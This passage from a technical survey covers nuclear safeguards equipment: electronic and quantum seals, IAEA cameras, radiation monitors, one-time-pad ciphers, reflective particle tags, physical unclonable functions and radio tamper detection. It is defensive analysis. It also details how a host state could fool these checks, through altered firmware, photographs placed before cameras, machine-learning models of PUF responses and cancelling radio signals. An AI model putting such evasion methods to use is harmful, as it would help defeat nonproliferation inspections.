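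Someone must also create the keys, load them into the right seals, keep copies safe and cancel any that leak. With shared keys, each reader becomes a target for theft. Public keys remove that risk, but the agency must still be sure that the public key on its list belongs to the seal on the door.

The firmware, the software built into the seal, is harder to check. A valid code shows that a message came from the seal and that nobody has changed it since, but the message could still be false. If someone altered the firmware in a factory or warehouse so that it ignored missing pulses on a certain date, the seal would produce a false log with valid codes. Hymel counts sophistication as an advantage because it makes an attack more complex, but it also gives the inspector more to check before trusting the seal than a metal cap would, since a cap has no software.

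Finally, a seal reader can encourage inspectors to end an inspection too soon. Smartt and colleagues describe a reader for the Ceramic Seal that signals that the inspection is complete if the seal reports good health and no tampering. The inspector checks the handheld computer's screen only if there is a problem. But the electronics do not monitor the wire, so an inspector who stops at the signal has not checked it. The designers also expect a physical inspection. It would be safer for the inspector to examine the wire and the body and record the result before the reader shows its own.

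### The quantum seal

*A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (Williams, Britt and Humble, 2015) addresses the imitation-light attack, in which an attacker measures ordinary light pulses and sends copies to the detector, which can in principle be exact. The laboratory prototype uses pairs of entangled photons, particles of light with a shared quantum state. One photon travels through the seal's fiber while its partner stays in a reference fiber inside a protected enclosure. Both then enter a beam splitter with two exits. The seal calculates *E* by taking the probability that the photons leave by different exits with perpendicular polarizations and subtracting the probability that they leave by the same exit with such polarizations. Without entanglement, *E* cannot exceed 0.5. A perfect source gives 1, and the prototype reached about 0.8. Quantum mechanics rules out exact copies of an unknown photon,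 so a substitute photon lowers *E* to 0.5 or less, as does a detour that changes the path length by more than about 0.3 millimeters.

Williams and colleagues calculate that, at the lower end of the noise they measured, a 10-second test has a better than 99.99 percent chance of detecting imitation light, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm. At the upper end, their formula gives about 93 percent against the best possible imitation, although an intrusion lasting a minute would span six such tests. The false alarm figure covers only random noise. Sudden pressure or heat on the fiber can also set off the alarm, which does not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack. The prototype's fibers were 20 meters long. With 1-kilometer fibers, a temperature difference of 10 °C would change the path length by 20 millimeters, so the equipment would have to correct continually for temperature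 changes. An attacker could also cut the power or try to swap in an identical fiber. Either should interrupt the light, but someone would then have to inspect the installation. The light source, detectors and computer must all sit in an enclosure that the host cannot enter, so the seal still depends on ordinary tamper protection.

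## Cameras and radiation sensors that run without an inspector

An electronic seal records when a door opened but not what went through it, so inspectors also install cameras and radiation detectors that run unattended. Cameras are most useful where little normally happens. Almost any crane movement at a storage pond for spent reactor fuel is worth examining, whereas a camera in a busy workshop takes thousands of pictures of ordinary work.

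The IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook describes a typical installation as two or more cameras that together cover the whole storage area. Pictures should be frequent enough to show any moving item at least twice, because one picture does not show which way the item was going. If moving a cask takes 40 minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every 20 minutes.

### From film to digital cameras

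From the early 1970s until the 1990s, the IAEA relied mainly on pairs of Minolta cameras that took single frames on 8-millimeter home-movie film. The system began as a stopgap, according to *IAEA Photo Surveillance*, a partly anecdotal history. Around 1990 it produced about 2,000 films a year, averaging 5,000 frames each, or about ten million pictures a year.

*Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards* (Gartner, Heaysman and colleagues, 1987) put the film system's reliability in 1986 at 95.7 percent, including human failures. But manufacturers had almost stopped making 8-millimeter film and cameras, and the agency had to re-equip some 290 nuclear facilities.

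*The modular integrated video system (MIVS)* (Gartner and Dawes, 1990) compares the film cameras with MIVS, the video system Sandia designed to replace them. A film held 7,200 black-and-white pictures, enough for 25 days at one every five minutes, or three months at one every 18 minutes. The frames carried no date or time, and nobody could look at them until a laboratory had developed the film. MIVS could record 26,000 pictures, enough for 90 days at five-minute intervals, each with a date, time and number. It also needed only about one five-hundredth as much light. It cost about $13,000, compared with $2,300 for a pair of film cameras.

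Events in 1978 delayed the routine use of video by about ten years. The recorder was the weak point of video systems, so MIVS had two that took alternate pictures. If one failed, the other would still record a picture every ten minutes. In a five-month test in 1988, the systems recorded over three million pictures without losing surveillance. Gartner and Dawes give a reliability of 98 percent for film over 7,000 pictures and slightly more for video over 26,000. If failures occur at random, film would be only about 93 percent reliable over 26,000 pictures.

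Video did less well in the field. Fortakov, Gaertner and colleagues reported in *Testing New Surveillance Equipment for Safeguards Applications* that single-channel television systems in particular contributed significantly to surveillance failures. In October 1995 the IAEA decided to switch to digital cameras. Another reason for the switch, according to Nuclear Engineering International, was that cheap digital components were taking over the market.

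The agency standardized on a digital module called the DCM 14, which compresses, authenticates, encrypts and stores pictures from an ordinary video camera. It has far fewer moving parts than a tape recorder, and it stores many more pictures:

| System | Pictures stored | Time covered at one picture every five minutes | Running time without outside power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film pair | 7,200 | 25 days | Always runs on two AA batteries |
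| MIVS video | 26,000 | 90 days | At least 3 hours |
| Portable DCM 14 camera | Up to 150,000 | About 17 months | Up to 100 days |

By 2011 the older DCM 14 systems were nearing the end of their expected life, and the agency planned to replace them with the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) between 2012 and 2020. NGSS can take color pictures as often as once a second, and one camera can record four fields of view at once. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) gives the interval between pictures as one second to ten minutes or more. Enrichment plants need short intervals, but longer ones are enough in a store where anyone removing material would first have to set up a crane.

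The agency's figure of better than 99.9 percent availability covers seals and other instruments as well as cameras, so it does not measure how much more reliable NGSS is than earlier systems. Unreliable recorders or obsolete parts led to each change in this history.

### From the lens to the reviewer

When an NGSS camera photographs a fuel pond, the light falls on a sensor inside a sealed core that also holds the critical electronics and the secret keys. The core has its own active tamper detection. Outside technicians can replace other parts of the camera without compromising the data.

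Designers can make a housing reveal entry in several ways. The DCM-C5, a safeguards camera that Smartt and Gastelum describe, has optical fibers in its walls, so a drill that cuts one interrupts the light. Its anodized surface also shows cuts. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets, which makes repairs easier to see. A light or pressure sensor inside a housing can also detect entry, but only if the host cannot reproduce the original conditions or erase the record. The host could defeat a light sensor, for example, by opening the housing in a dark room.

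The electronics compress the picture, attach the date and time, and calculate a digital signature with a private key, as RMSA seals do. Checking the signature takes only the public key, so the agency can share a camera with another inspectorate without sharing a secret key. Older safeguards equipment mostly used shared secret keys, according to Sandia National Laboratories' training slides *Cryptography in Safeguards* (2013). The slides also describe how a sensor can generate both keys itself and release only the public one, so nobody handles the private key. As with seals, the agency must still know it has the right public key, or the host could substitute its own and sign false pictures with the matching private key.

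The camera can also encrypt the picture, mainly to protect the host's commercial and industrial secrets while the data crosses a network. Encryption can hide equipment faults from a cheat as well. A cheat who learned that a backup battery had failed would know that cutting the main power might stop the equipment, so the agency may need to keep the failure report confidential until someone has fixed the battery.

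The camera stores its own copy of each picture. If the building loses power, batteries keep the camera running, and it can send the missing pictures later.

Where the state allows remote monitoring, the data goes to Vienna over the Internet or by satellite. Elsewhere, inspectors collect it in person. In 2010 the agency had remote connections to 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitoring systems.

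Inspectors may review pictures sent remotely to Vienna only every few weeks. Computers collect reports on battery levels, faults and tampering every night, and technicians normally review these reports daily, with delays of up to three working days. The agency could therefore learn of a broken camera within days but take weeks to discover an undeclared removal that a working camera had clearly recorded.

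### What a valid signature proves

Like the codes in an electronic seal's log, a valid signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has changed it since. But the camera signs whatever picture reaches its sensor. If the host placed a screen or a large photograph of a quiet pond in front of the lens, the camera would produce a correctly signed picture that didn't show the real pond. If the camera takes a picture every five minutes, someone could put the photograph in place between two exposures. An interval of one second would make this much harder.

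In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect tampering that blocks a camera's view. If the far wall is 15 meters away and the laser measures half a meter, something is in the way. A host that knew about the laser might leave a hole for the beam, so measuring at several unpredictable points would be harder to defeat than measuring at one fixed point.

A camera can still take and sign pictures in the dark, but they will not show whether anybody moved the fuel. The IAEA therefore developed a battery-powered lamp to back up the building's lights.

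As with an electronic seal, a signature does not show that the software has not falsified the data. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, examines how an adversary could alter equipment during design, manufacture, delivery or maintenance. Modifications made after the independent vulnerability check can introduce new weaknesses. The agency typically runs unattended systems for 90 days before installing them. This exposes early component failures, but malicious software could run normally during the test and falsify data afterwards. Haddal and colleagues recommend inspecting equipment for added or counterfeit parts and checking software against a digital fingerprint sent by a separate route.

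### Counting fuel and measuring enrichment

Radiation monitors can work in places too radioactive for inspectors. In 2016 the IAEA had about 160 unattended monitoring systems with 700 detectors and other sensors in more than 40 countries. A typical system has detectors near the material and a sealed cabinet containing a computer, data storage and backup power.

Such monitors are useful at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, because a seal on the reactor would be impractical. Operators replace several bundles of fuel a day, often while the reactor is running. A core discharge monitor uses neutron and gamma detectors to register each irradiated bundle as it leaves the core. Further along the route to the storage pond, a bundle counter uses gamma detectors with a narrow field of view, and the order in which they respond shows which way the fuel is moving. The counter can also count bundles that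 travel in pairs, as they usually do. Separate monitors cover access ports outside the normal route.

Inspectors compare these records with the operator's declaration. If the core monitor registers 12 bundles and the counter at the pond registers 10, two bundles may have gone elsewhere, or one of the instruments may have miscounted.

Enrichment plants pose a different problem. They increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material. The IAEA first used its online enrichment monitor at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016. A sodium iodide detector counts gamma rays from uranium-235 in the gas flowing through a pipe. The count rate, *C*, is proportional to the amount of uranium-235. The total amount of gas is proportional to its pressure, *p*, divided by its absolute temperature, *T*. The enrichment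 is therefore

enrichment = *k* × *C* × *T* / *p*

where *k* is a calibration constant. Doubling the pressure at the same enrichment doubles both the count rate and the total amount of gas, so the result stays the same. In practice, the calculation also has to allow for gamma rays from other sources, such as uranium stuck to the pipe wall.

Under this formula, a cheat could understate enrichment by making the pressure sensor read too high. If it reads 10 percent too high, gas enriched to 5 percent appears to be about 4.5 percent. To make 60 percent look like 5 percent, the sensor would have to read 12 times too high, which should be obvious to anyone who knows how the plant operates. The agency encloses all the components in sealed boxes, connects them with special tubing and uses a special paint to reveal tampering. The monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe, so inspectors still need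 to know that the host has not built a bypass.

The older continuous enrichment monitor showed only whether the uranium was low enriched. The new one calculates the enrichment continuously, so inspectors need to take fewer samples.

### Using cameras and sensors together

A camera can show a crane lowering a cask onto a truck, but not whether the cask holds spent fuel or scrap. A neutron detector can help distinguish them, but cannot show why its reading changed. Fournier describes how the IAEA combines cameras with radiation detectors when an operator moves spent fuel into dry storage. A battery-powered neutron detector on the cask monitors the contents for changes on the way. At the storage silo, gamma detectors monitor the loading while cameras record the transfer. The gamma detectors sit at different heights, so they also show which way the fuel is moving.

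If the radiation in the silo rises while the pictures show no activity, someone may have put a false scene in front of the camera, or the detector may be faulty. If the crane lowers a cask and the radiation does not change, the cask may be empty. To deceive both instruments, the host would have to fake the scene and a matching radiation signal at the same time.

Combining a camera with a radiation sensor is only useful if one attack or failure cannot disable both. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States recommend at least two cameras for monitoring uranium cylinders at enrichment plants, in case one fails, gets knocked or has its view blocked. However, a power cut that turns off the lights would blind both cameras. A radiation detector does not need light, and the researchers found in simulations that radiation readings could record the cylinders' movements.

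### Automated review of the pictures

If the agency's nearly 1,400 cameras each took one picture every five minutes, they would take about 147 million a year. Inspectors devote considerable resources to reviewing such pictures, according to Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, introduces newer review software from the IAEA and the European Commission. The agency's earlier software already decrypted pictures, authenticated them and marked those in which the scene had changed.

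Scene-change detection compares pictures, so it can react to a shadow as well as a cask. A machine-learning system could instead learn to recognize casks, cranes and people, but it would save much work only if its error rates were very low. If it hypothetically flagged one picture in 1,000 by mistake, inspectors would still have to review 147,000 false alarms a year, or about 400 a day.

Missed events matter more, and the software's misses probably wouldn't be independent from one picture to the next. Software that fails to recognize a cask under a tarpaulin may fail in every picture, and a cheat could choose the tarpaulin for that reason. If misses were independent, software that misses the cask in 20 percent of pictures would overlook it in all ten pictures of a removal only about once in ten million removals. Because they probably aren't, an average error rate on ordinary pictures is a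 poor guide to security. A better test would have people try to hide a removal from the software. The agency treats the pictures as confidential, so it is difficult for outside researchers to run such tests on real ones.

### The 2007 case against standard encryption

Johnston, Timmons and Warner argued in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (2007) that seals and standard data protection are not enough against a state. Their most serious objection was that a host who opens an instrument undetected can copy the secret key, or change readings before the electronics protect them. They did not trust seals to reveal the entry, and they considered the mechanical switches common on equipment cabinets about as useful as no tamper detection. Even if the instrument detects an intruder, erasing a 256-byte key from one common type of memory takes more than 120 microseconds,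 which might be long enough for the intruder to interrupt it.

They had three other objections:

- Standard methods are secure only until someone finds better mathematics or builds a powerful enough computer.
- The host usually knows both the true readings and their encrypted form, which makes it easier to work out the key.
- The calculations are difficult for small, cheap processors.

Johnston and colleagues proposed a cipher called the One-Time Pad of Digit Substitutions (OPODS). For each digit, the instrument uses a new random table that replaces every possible digit with another. If a detector reads 7 and the table turns 7 into 2, the instrument records 2 and immediately erases the table. The inspectors keep a copy of the table, so they can turn 2 back into 7.

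A host who breaks in later may know that the true reading was 7 and see that the instrument recorded 2. To change the reading to 0, the host must guess which digit the table would have substituted for 0, and the nine digits other than 2 are equally likely. An ordinary one-time pad, which adds a random number to each digit, lacks this protection because the host could subtract 7 from 2 to recover the random number, then use it to encrypt a 0. OPODS uses the 16 hexadecimal digits, which reduces the chance of faking one digit to 1 in 15 and of faking five to about 1 in 760,000. Readings from before a break-in therefore stay protected even if nobody detects the break-in.

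Future readings are harder to protect because the instrument still contains unused tables. It chooses among 100 of them at a time, in an order that depends on a secret two-byte number. It can erase that number in about two microseconds if it detects an intruder, but if it misses the intrusion, the host can fake future readings. OPODS therefore still depends partly on tamper detection.

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OPODS has other drawbacks. Each byte of data requires 11 to 16 bytes of secret tables, which inspectors must generate from a physical source of randomness and install without anyone copying them. A 4-gigabyte memory stick could protect one two-byte reading per second for almost three years, but a camera taking one picture a second at the DCM 14's most compressed setting would use up to about 18 gigabytes of tables a day. OPODS also cannot prove to a third party that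 a reading is authentic, since the inspectors have the tables and could fake the reading themselves. Johnston and colleagues consider this a minor loss because a signature would not persuade a skeptical government to accept the data anyway.

Some of Johnston and colleagues' objections to standard methods have weakened. NGSS cameras already use public-key cryptography, so the calculations are practical. Designers of modern ciphers and signatures aim to keep the key secret even if an adversary knows the messages. Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a supercomputer would need a billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. The elliptic-curve signatures that Sandia recommended typically use 32-byte private keys, each of which would take about 15 microseconds to erase at the speed Johnston and colleagues give.

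Other methods can also protect old readings. An instrument that transmits its data promptly leaves a copy in Vienna that the host cannot change. Johnston and colleagues also suggest using a different authentication key for each message and erasing the key afterwards. This needs less storage than OPODS but lacks its mathematical guarantee.

The objection about physical access applies to OPODS too. Neither method protects against a host who changes a reading before the instrument encrypts or signs it, or who puts a false scene in front of the lens.

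### Signatures that must last for years

Safeguards cameras stay in use for a long time. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, dated the NGSS technology to about 2007 and expected the agency to need replacements from 2025. The new cameras should operate for at least ten years after installation. Haddal and colleagues warn that the slow approval process can leave new equipment without the security it will need five to ten years later.

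A mathematical advance or a sufficiently large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures by making it possible to compute the private key from the public one. The host of a camera still in use could then sign false pictures without opening the housing. Pictures that the agency has already checked and stored in Vienna are at less risk, because breaking the signature does not change the stored copies. But their signatures would no longer help convince another government that the agency had not made the pictures itself. The agency could preserve this evidence by signing its archive again with a stronger method before the old one is broken.

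Cameras in the field would need new software and keys, and perhaps new hardware if their processors could not handle the stronger method. Remote updates would save many visits, but they would also give an adversary another way to install false software. Each camera would therefore have to verify that an update came from the agency, using a signature method that was still secure when the update arrived.

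## Fingerprints that are hard to copy: from reflective particles to silicon

A camera's signature depends on a secret key, which a host might steal or one day calculate. Inspectors can instead identify an object by a random physical pattern, such as crystals scattered in glue or the roughness of a metal surface. Even after studying the pattern for years, the host can cheat only by making a convincing copy or moving the pattern intact to another object. Nearly all the evidence that these are hard to do comes from theory and laboratory measurement.

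### The reflective particle tag

Sandia developed the reflective particle tag to identify individual missiles under START, although Washington and Moscow eventually settled for serial numbers. In 1992 Tolk, in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, set out four principles of counterfeiting that a Sandia colleague, Don Bauder, had developed:

- Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design, as counterfeiters did with the holograms on credit cards.
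- A counterfeiter can duplicate any surface feature, at least at magnifications practical for use in the field.
- A counterfeiter can duplicate any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated.
- The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one that a random process has produced.

The tag relies on the last principle. An inspector mixes crushed hematite, the mineral in the Cobra 5 seal's body, into a clear adhesive, paints the mixture onto the object and hardens the adhesive with ultraviolet light. The crystals settle at random positions, depths and angles, and their flat facets act as tiny mirrors.

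To read the tag, the inspector attaches a camera to a frame around it and photographs the tag under four lights, one at a time. A facet appears in a picture only if it lies within a degree or two of the angle that reflects that light into the lens. Each picture shows scattered bright points, like a starry sky, and the pattern differs from one light to the next.

A printed photograph of the tag would fail because it would show the same bright spots under every light. A counterfeiter would have to position and tilt thousands of crystals correctly. Tolk, a developer of the tag, wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a well-designed one, even though a state might spend several million dollars trying to copy each tag. Techniques for positioning tiny parts have improved since then.

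The tag is hard to move because its adhesive is meant to stick to the object more strongly than it holds itself together. If someone peels the tag, it breaks into small pieces and scrambles the crystals. Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, pulled samples of a newer epoxy version off several materials. The samples typically broke inside the epoxy, as intended, but on painted steel at −50 °C the paint came off first. A cheat might therefore try to lift a tag together with the paint under it, which is a reason to strip the paint before applying the tag.

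Tolk found that experienced operators could match pictures by eye very reliably, but could not always tell whether one "constellation" had moved slightly. A careful counterfeit would contain that kind of small shift. Sandia therefore had a computer align the new picture with the old one, subtract one from the other and measure the light left over.

Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, tested a later program on 4,932 pictures of 244 tags. The program finds distinctive spots in two pictures, pairs up those that look alike, and searches for the single shift, rotation and change of scale that lines up the most pairs. In about 1.2 million comparisons, an average of 45 percent of the spots lined up when the tag and the light were the same, and 0.02 percent when the tags were different. The worst genuine match, which was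 poorly focused, scored 3.28 percent and the best false match scored 0.46 percent, so any threshold between the two would have produced no errors.

Changing the light altered the picture as much as changing the tag, so each extra light adds what is effectively a new fingerprint.

These results show that tags made at random do not resemble each other, but none of the 244 tags was an attempted copy, so the results do not measure how well a forgery would score. The program also could not detect changes to a small area of a tag. A year later, Merkle and colleagues were still working on how to distinguish an accidental scratch from a deliberate cut. Their own prototype completed 86 percent of 1,543 trials on three tags and confirmed the tag in every completed trial. Most of the rest failed because the software could not read the printed label.

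### Reading a tag without touching it

The docking frame needs a flat surface, and a host may not want an inspector's equipment to touch a weapon. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues add in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* that certification can be easier if the reader never touches the object.

*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes the resulting reader, which works from about 10 centimeters away. The inspector moves it until two sets of crosshairs line up on a screen. The camera then takes about 100 pictures in just over a second while three lights flash in turn, and the software keeps the four sharpest pictures for each light.

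Because hands shake, the handheld reader accepts facets within about 6 degrees of the ideal angle, compared with 1.7 degrees for the docked reader. About 12 times as many crystals therefore appear in each picture, but a counterfeiter would not need to tilt each one as precisely. To compensate, the camera records the crystals' shapes and positions in finer detail. Smartt and colleagues estimate very roughly that the new pictures score three times higher on a measure of how unlikely two tags are to look alike, but they had no way to calculate how hard a tag would be to copy.

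The team tested the reader on two tags. In 24 comparisons of a tag with itself, between 7.9 and 35.6 percent of the features matched, while almost none matched between different tags. The team arbitrarily set the passing threshold at 5 percent. All 24 comparisons passed, but the lowest score was less than three percentage points above the threshold. A laboratory test of only two tags cannot show how often weathered tags would fail.

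### Fingerprints already in the object

An owner who refuses to have crystals glued to a missile might accept a method that uses the missile's own surface. Palm and DeVolpi developed one at Argonne National Laboratory and described it in *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier (Tag)* (1995). The inspector makes a plastic cast of a small patch of the surface and usually covers the patch with something like a bar-code label. A laboratory photographs the cast with an electron microscope and compares it with casts from later inspections. According to their *Intrinsic-Surface-Tag Image Authentication*, the casts capture details smaller than a thousandth of a millimeter. DeVolpi also suggested taking casts of joints, welds and fasteners, where opening the joint should damage the pattern.

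Under Bauder's principles, a counterfeiter can duplicate any surface feature, which counts against this method. A forger could also cast the surface as the inspector does, then use the cast as a mold to reproduce it. The method is therefore secure only if the forger's copy loses some of the finest detail. An electron microscope might reveal the loss, but only after the inspector's cast reached the laboratory.

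Ultrasound can identify an object from the material beneath its surface. A probe sends a pulse into the metal, and the internal structure reflects a pattern of echoes that depends on the material and the exact spot probed. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) describes a blind test in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used these echoes to identify one of five inert training items. The laboratory expressed high confidence in the method, but a random guess would be right one time in five, so a test this small gives little information about the error rate.

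Wear affects all these fingerprints. A scratch removes part of a surface pattern, and corrosion or fresh paint can change all of it, so Argonne covers the patch. A clear overcoat can protect reflective particle tags from moisture and abrasion. The inside of a metal part changes more slowly, but its echoes also depend on the temperature and on how well the probe touches the surface.

### How close a match has to be

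No two readings of the same tag are identical, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to allow. Suppose a reader turns each fingerprint into 1,000 independent bits. Two unrelated tags agree on each bit half the time, so they differ in about 500 bits. The standard deviation, the typical spread around that average, is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. If noise flips 10 percent of the bits between two readings of the same tag, they differ in about 100 bits, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5.

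If the inspector accepts a tag when no more than 300 bits differ, an unrelated tag would pass only if its number of differing bits fell more than 12 standard deviations below average, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10³⁵. A genuine tag would fail only if its number were 21 standard deviations above average, which is even less likely. A threshold of 250 would make the two margins equal, but 300 leaves more room for wear.

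If wear randomizes a share *w* of the bits, the expected difference for a genuine tag becomes 100 + 400*w*. Damage to a fifth of the tag raises the expected difference to 180, and the tag still passes easily. Damage to half raises it to 300, and the tag fails about half the time.

A cheat can exploit the same tolerance. Cutting through a fifth of the tag and filling the gap with new crystals also produces about 180 differences, so the tag passes. The software therefore has to check where the differences are as well as how many there are. Gonzales and colleagues' program could not yet check where they were.

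The calculation also assumes that the bits are independent, but in real pictures neighboring points tend to be bright or dark together. In an extreme case, the 1,000 bits might be 100 blocks of ten identical bits. The averages would stay the same, but the standard deviation for unrelated tags would rise from 16 to 50. The threshold would then be only four standard deviations away, and about 1 unrelated tag in 25,000 would pass. At that rate, a state could make tens of thousands of tags and use one that happened to match.

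### Physical unclonable functions

A host can photograph a reflective particle tag under all four lights and so learn everything that a copy must reproduce. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose random structure gives repeatable responses that its maker cannot deliberately reproduce. The inspector chooses a measurement, called the challenge, and the object's structure determines the result, called the response. A PUF can make it much harder for the host to record every response, because it offers a vast number of possible challenges.

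Before leaving, the inspector records the responses to a random selection of challenges and keeps the list secret. Later the inspector sends one of these challenges to the site, and the host has to measure the object and return the response. The exchange can use an open line, because the inspector never uses the same challenge twice.

One of the first examples, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a small block of clear epoxy containing tiny glass spheres. MIT News reported in 2002 that the positions of the spheres hold around a trillion bits of data. Laser light bounces between the spheres and leaves a speckled pattern, which changes completely if the laser moves slightly or strikes the block from a different angle.

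The researchers turned each pattern into 2,400 bits, but these varied only as much as about 233 independent bits would. Readings of the same block after ordinary handling differed in 25 percent of their bits, much more than the 10 percent in the example above. The researchers could compensate by taking readings from more angles, because each angle added nearly independent information. Drilling a hole half a millimeter wide changed 46 percent of the bits, so the damaged block looked almost like an unrelated one.

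Reading such a pattern normally takes a camera and a computer. Washington State University's *New technology safeguards radioactive weapons and waste* describes a seal that an inspector could check by eye. Nanoparticles in the seal scatter a specially shaped laser beam so that a chosen image appears, and tampering makes the image disappear.

### Fingerprints in silicon

Computer chips contain random variations too, because no factory can make two transistors exactly alike. When a common type of memory receives power, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight imbalances make most cells settle the same way every time. The resulting pattern of 0s and 1s identifies the chip. The chip can also turn this pattern into a secret key each time it starts, using error correction to compensate for the cells that vary, so it does not have to store the key while the power is off.

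*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) classes such memory as a "weak" PUF, meaning it offers few independent responses. Anyone who reads the start-up pattern once can replay it, so the chip must never reveal it. Flash memory can also provide a fingerprint, but that fingerprint changes as the cells age and lose charge, according to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026).

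Sandia used a PUF to make a seal that can respond to a remote reader. *New tamper-detecting seal is tough to fool* (Salem, 2015) describes SecuritySeal, an adhesive film slightly bigger than a credit card. Lifting or sliding the film changes the electrical resistance of a network inside it. This changes the private key derived from the network, so the seal can no longer answer the reader correctly. Salem quotes a Sandia manager as saying that nobody can counterfeit the seal's signature, but the article describes no attempt to do so.

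"Strong" PUFs offer enough challenges for an inspector to use a new one each time. The best-known design, the arbiter PUF, sends two electrical signals through a chain of stages at the same time. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the two paths cross or run parallel. A circuit at the end outputs one bit, depending on which signal arrives first. A chain of 64 stages has about 18 billion billion possible challenges.

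However, in the standard description of this circuit, all those responses depend on only 64 delay differences, which combine in a simple way. A computer model trained on a modest number of challenges and responses can learn to predict the rest, so a host could remove the chip and still answer the inspector's challenges. Some more complicated designs have the same weakness. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, cite the Interpose PUF, which was proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020. Another design appeared in 2020 and was broken in 2024. Good scores on standard tests of randomness did not reliably predict which designs would resist these attacks.

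Designers have responded by hiding more of the circuit's behavior. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a system that scrambles each challenge before it reaches the delay circuit and converts the response into a coded token before releasing it, so an outside attacker never sees the raw data needed to train a model. But the delay circuit is no harder to predict, so the defense depends on keeping the host away from the wiring inside the chip. *TroPUF* (2026) examines another risk, that someone might add hidden malicious circuits to the PUF.

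As of 2026, the field had no accepted measure of how well a PUF resists machine-learning models that predict its responses. Fei and colleagues propose one that estimates how much a given set of responses reveals about the next, whichever learning method the attacker uses. They apply it to the configurable tristate PUF, a newer design that nobody has yet broken. The measure could replace a designer's assurance of security with a number, but it covers only what an attacker can infer from observed responses, and a host with a laboratory can also open the chip. How well PUFs resist these attacks also matters for proposals to use them to identify individual AI chips.

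### Radio fingerprints of rooms and computer cases

A whole room can also serve as a PUF. Radio waves bounce off the walls and everything inside, so the signal that travels from one antenna to another depends on where each object stands. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues tested this in a 6-meter-long steel shipping container holding empty steel drums (*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, 2023). They installed two antennas and 20 small motorized aluminum mirrors. A challenge sets the angle of every mirror, and the response is the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz.

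The inspector would visit once to install the equipment, record responses to secret challenges and seal the room. After that, the inspector would send challenges remotely, and the host would have to answer them within a short time. The inspector could mix in random challenges with no recorded answers, and the host could not tell which responses the inspector was able to check.

Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge stayed far more alike than responses to different challenges. Moving one drum by about a millimeter changed the response by more than three standard deviations above the average variation in an undisturbed room. Moving it 7.5 millimeters had as much effect as removing it. If the variation were normally distributed, about 1 response in 740 from an undisturbed room would also exceed a three-standard-deviation limit. An inspector who checked one response an hour would get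 about one false alarm a month, and would need further responses before accusing anyone.

Each mirror has 200 positions, but neighboring positions give similar responses, so Tobisch and colleagues count only about eight useful ones. That still leaves about 10¹⁸ challenges, which would take around 15 billion years to measure at 0.4 seconds each.

A host would not need to measure every response if it could train a model to predict them. With 16 to 20 mirrors, the team's best neural network could not do this after training on about a million responses. Extrapolating from its progress, the team estimated that it would succeed with 20 mirrors after 11 million responses, which would take about eight weeks to collect. A forger would need even better predictions than the team counted as success to fool an inspector consistently. But weapons may stay in storage for years, and the host could collect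 the data while leaving the room untouched, then empty it once the model was good enough. More mirrors would increase the data needed, so long-term storage would require many more than 20, or regular visits to change the room's contents and start again.

A similar technique can detect intrusion into a computer. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues put two antennas inside a working server and had a robot push a needle 1 millimeter thick 40 millimeters deep through holes in the lid. Over ten days, they varied the processor's workload to make its temperature rise and fall. They ignored the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal operation and set the detection threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarms in the data. The system then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips costing less than $5, it detected the needle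 at 90 to 108 positions.

Those 117 positions were all in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. The lid had about 50 other usable holes, most of them in a region where internal parts blocked the signal. Areas close to the metal walls were also hard to monitor. A designer who finds these gaps before an attacker does could cover some of them with extra antennas.

Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not predict how a needle would affect the signal. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who builds a replica of the computer, uses it to measure the needle's effect, and transmits a radio signal that cancels that effect. They defend against this with a panel inside the case, whose 64 elements can each switch between two ways of reflecting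 radio waves. An attacker who doesn't know the panel's setting cannot calculate the right canceling signal. At the frequencies where the panel had the most influence, fewer than 10 percent of simulated attacks escaped detection. Security then depends on keeping the settings secret, much as the security of a camera's signature depends on keeping its key secret.

The panel also helped with an ordinary source of error, the computer's cooling fan. The team inserted a needle 0.3 millimeters thick to a depth of 20 millimeters at 250 positions, using a narrow band of frequencies. They compared random panel settings with one chosen to minimize the fan's effect:

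| Panel setting | Fan during test | Fan when threshold was set | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
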